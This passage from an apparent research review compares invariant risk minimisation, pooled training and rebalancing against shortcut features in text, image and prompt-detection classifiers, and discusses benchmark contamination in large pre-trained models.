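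In all nine combinations of text and shortcut, IRM was more accurate on the reversed data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and less accurate on data resembling the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The table shows three of the nine. Its last column gives the share of future datasets that must have the reversed shortcut for IRM to be more accurate on average, assuming the rest resemble the training data.

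| Text and shortcut | Familiar data, pooled | Familiar data, IRM | Reversed data, pooled | Reversed data, IRM | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, word depends on label | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% | 4% |
| Books, hidden common cause | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% | 21% |
| News, selected examples | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 36% |

In all nine cases, the break-even share is between 4% and 36%. IRM can therefore be worth using even if a complete reversal is fairly unlikely, but it is a poor choice for someone who expects none.

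A more realistic test used short biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. Grunenwald and colleagues sampled two training environments so that gender and profession matched the typical pairing in 99% of examples in one and 80% in the other, and they made some labels wrong. On test data with the correlation reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% for pooled training and 78.8% for IRM. IRM improved accuracy for every pair, but reached only 47.1% for attorneys and paralegals.

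The benefit was smaller when the shortcut had a meaning of its own. In another dataset, the name Morgan Freeman appeared mostly in positive film reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A moderate penalty raised overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as large raised accuracy on reviews with a misleading name from 57.4% to 67.1%, but lowered it on unmodified reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%.

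These experiments differ from the benchmarks in two ways that favour IRM. First, the researchers knew the shortcut and built environments that exposed it. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM brought little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when they were built to differ in a known bias. Somebody who knows the shortcut this well could often rebalance the data instead, and the 2026 study did not compare IRM with rebalancing. Second, the linear classifier in the main experiments had at most a few thousand parameters and at least 70,000 training examples, so it could not memorise them all, and the theorem by Wald and colleagues about interpolating models does not apply.

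Specialised methods also beat pooled training in other constructed tests, though the gains depend on the setup. With medical data, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found significant gains only when the added spurious correlation was extreme, and even then the methods did much worse than a model trained without the correlation. On Colored MNIST, Eastwood and colleagues obtained 27.9% accuracy with pooled training alone, 52.5% with IRM alone, and 69.7% with IRM after a preliminary period of pooled training.

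Rebalancing also works well on such data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed disturbance to the images in Waterbirds and treated those whose predicted label changed as exceptions to the shortcut. Rebalancing with these guessed subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while rebalancing with the true subgroups gave 85.8%.

Small subgroups can make model selection unreliable here too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that accuracy averaged over subgroups was much higher on validation data than on test data. When the validation set has only two minority examples, a long search may find a model that classifies both correctly by chance. On one version of CelebA, the researchers used validation accuracy to choose which layer of the network to correct, and chose the wrong one.

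### Larger pre-trained models

Large pre-trained models score well on the older image benchmarks, but this may not mean they generalise better. CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, has high accuracy on these benchmarks without being trained on their images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the benchmarks are too easy for such models, possibly because similar images were in the pre-training data. If a model has already seen many sketches, for example, testing it on sketches doesn't show how well it generalises to a new environment. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that attributes much of the apparent success of large models to this kind of contamination.

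Pre-training also doesn't stop a model from learning a shortcut in the data for its final task. In the text study, models trained on pooled data with fixed pre-trained features scored below 15% accuracy in two of the nine cases. The pre-trained robot policy π0 relied on a shortcut too.

Larger language models have similar difficulties. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the internal features of language models and are trained on pooled datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 8.4 points lower on a dataset left out of training than in ordinary testing. The researchers tried seven standard remedies, most of them on this model, including reweighting and training the features to hide which dataset an example came from. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7, although the tuning was not exhaustive. The largest loss came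 from removing the directions that identify the dataset. The researchers attribute this to overlap with the directions that identify malicious prompts, which means that removing dataset information also removes some of the information needed for detection.

Removing directions can work when there is better evidence about which ones are spurious. The 2026 version of *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues) uses pairs of inputs that should have the same label, such as one bird on two backgrounds. It finds the directions in which the pairs' pre-trained features differ most, removes them, and trains a classifier on what remains. On versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, this raised average test accuracy with all eight training objectives tested, including pooled training and group DRO. The pairs supply information that a pooled dataset does not normally contain, and someone has to decide which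 differences should not matter.
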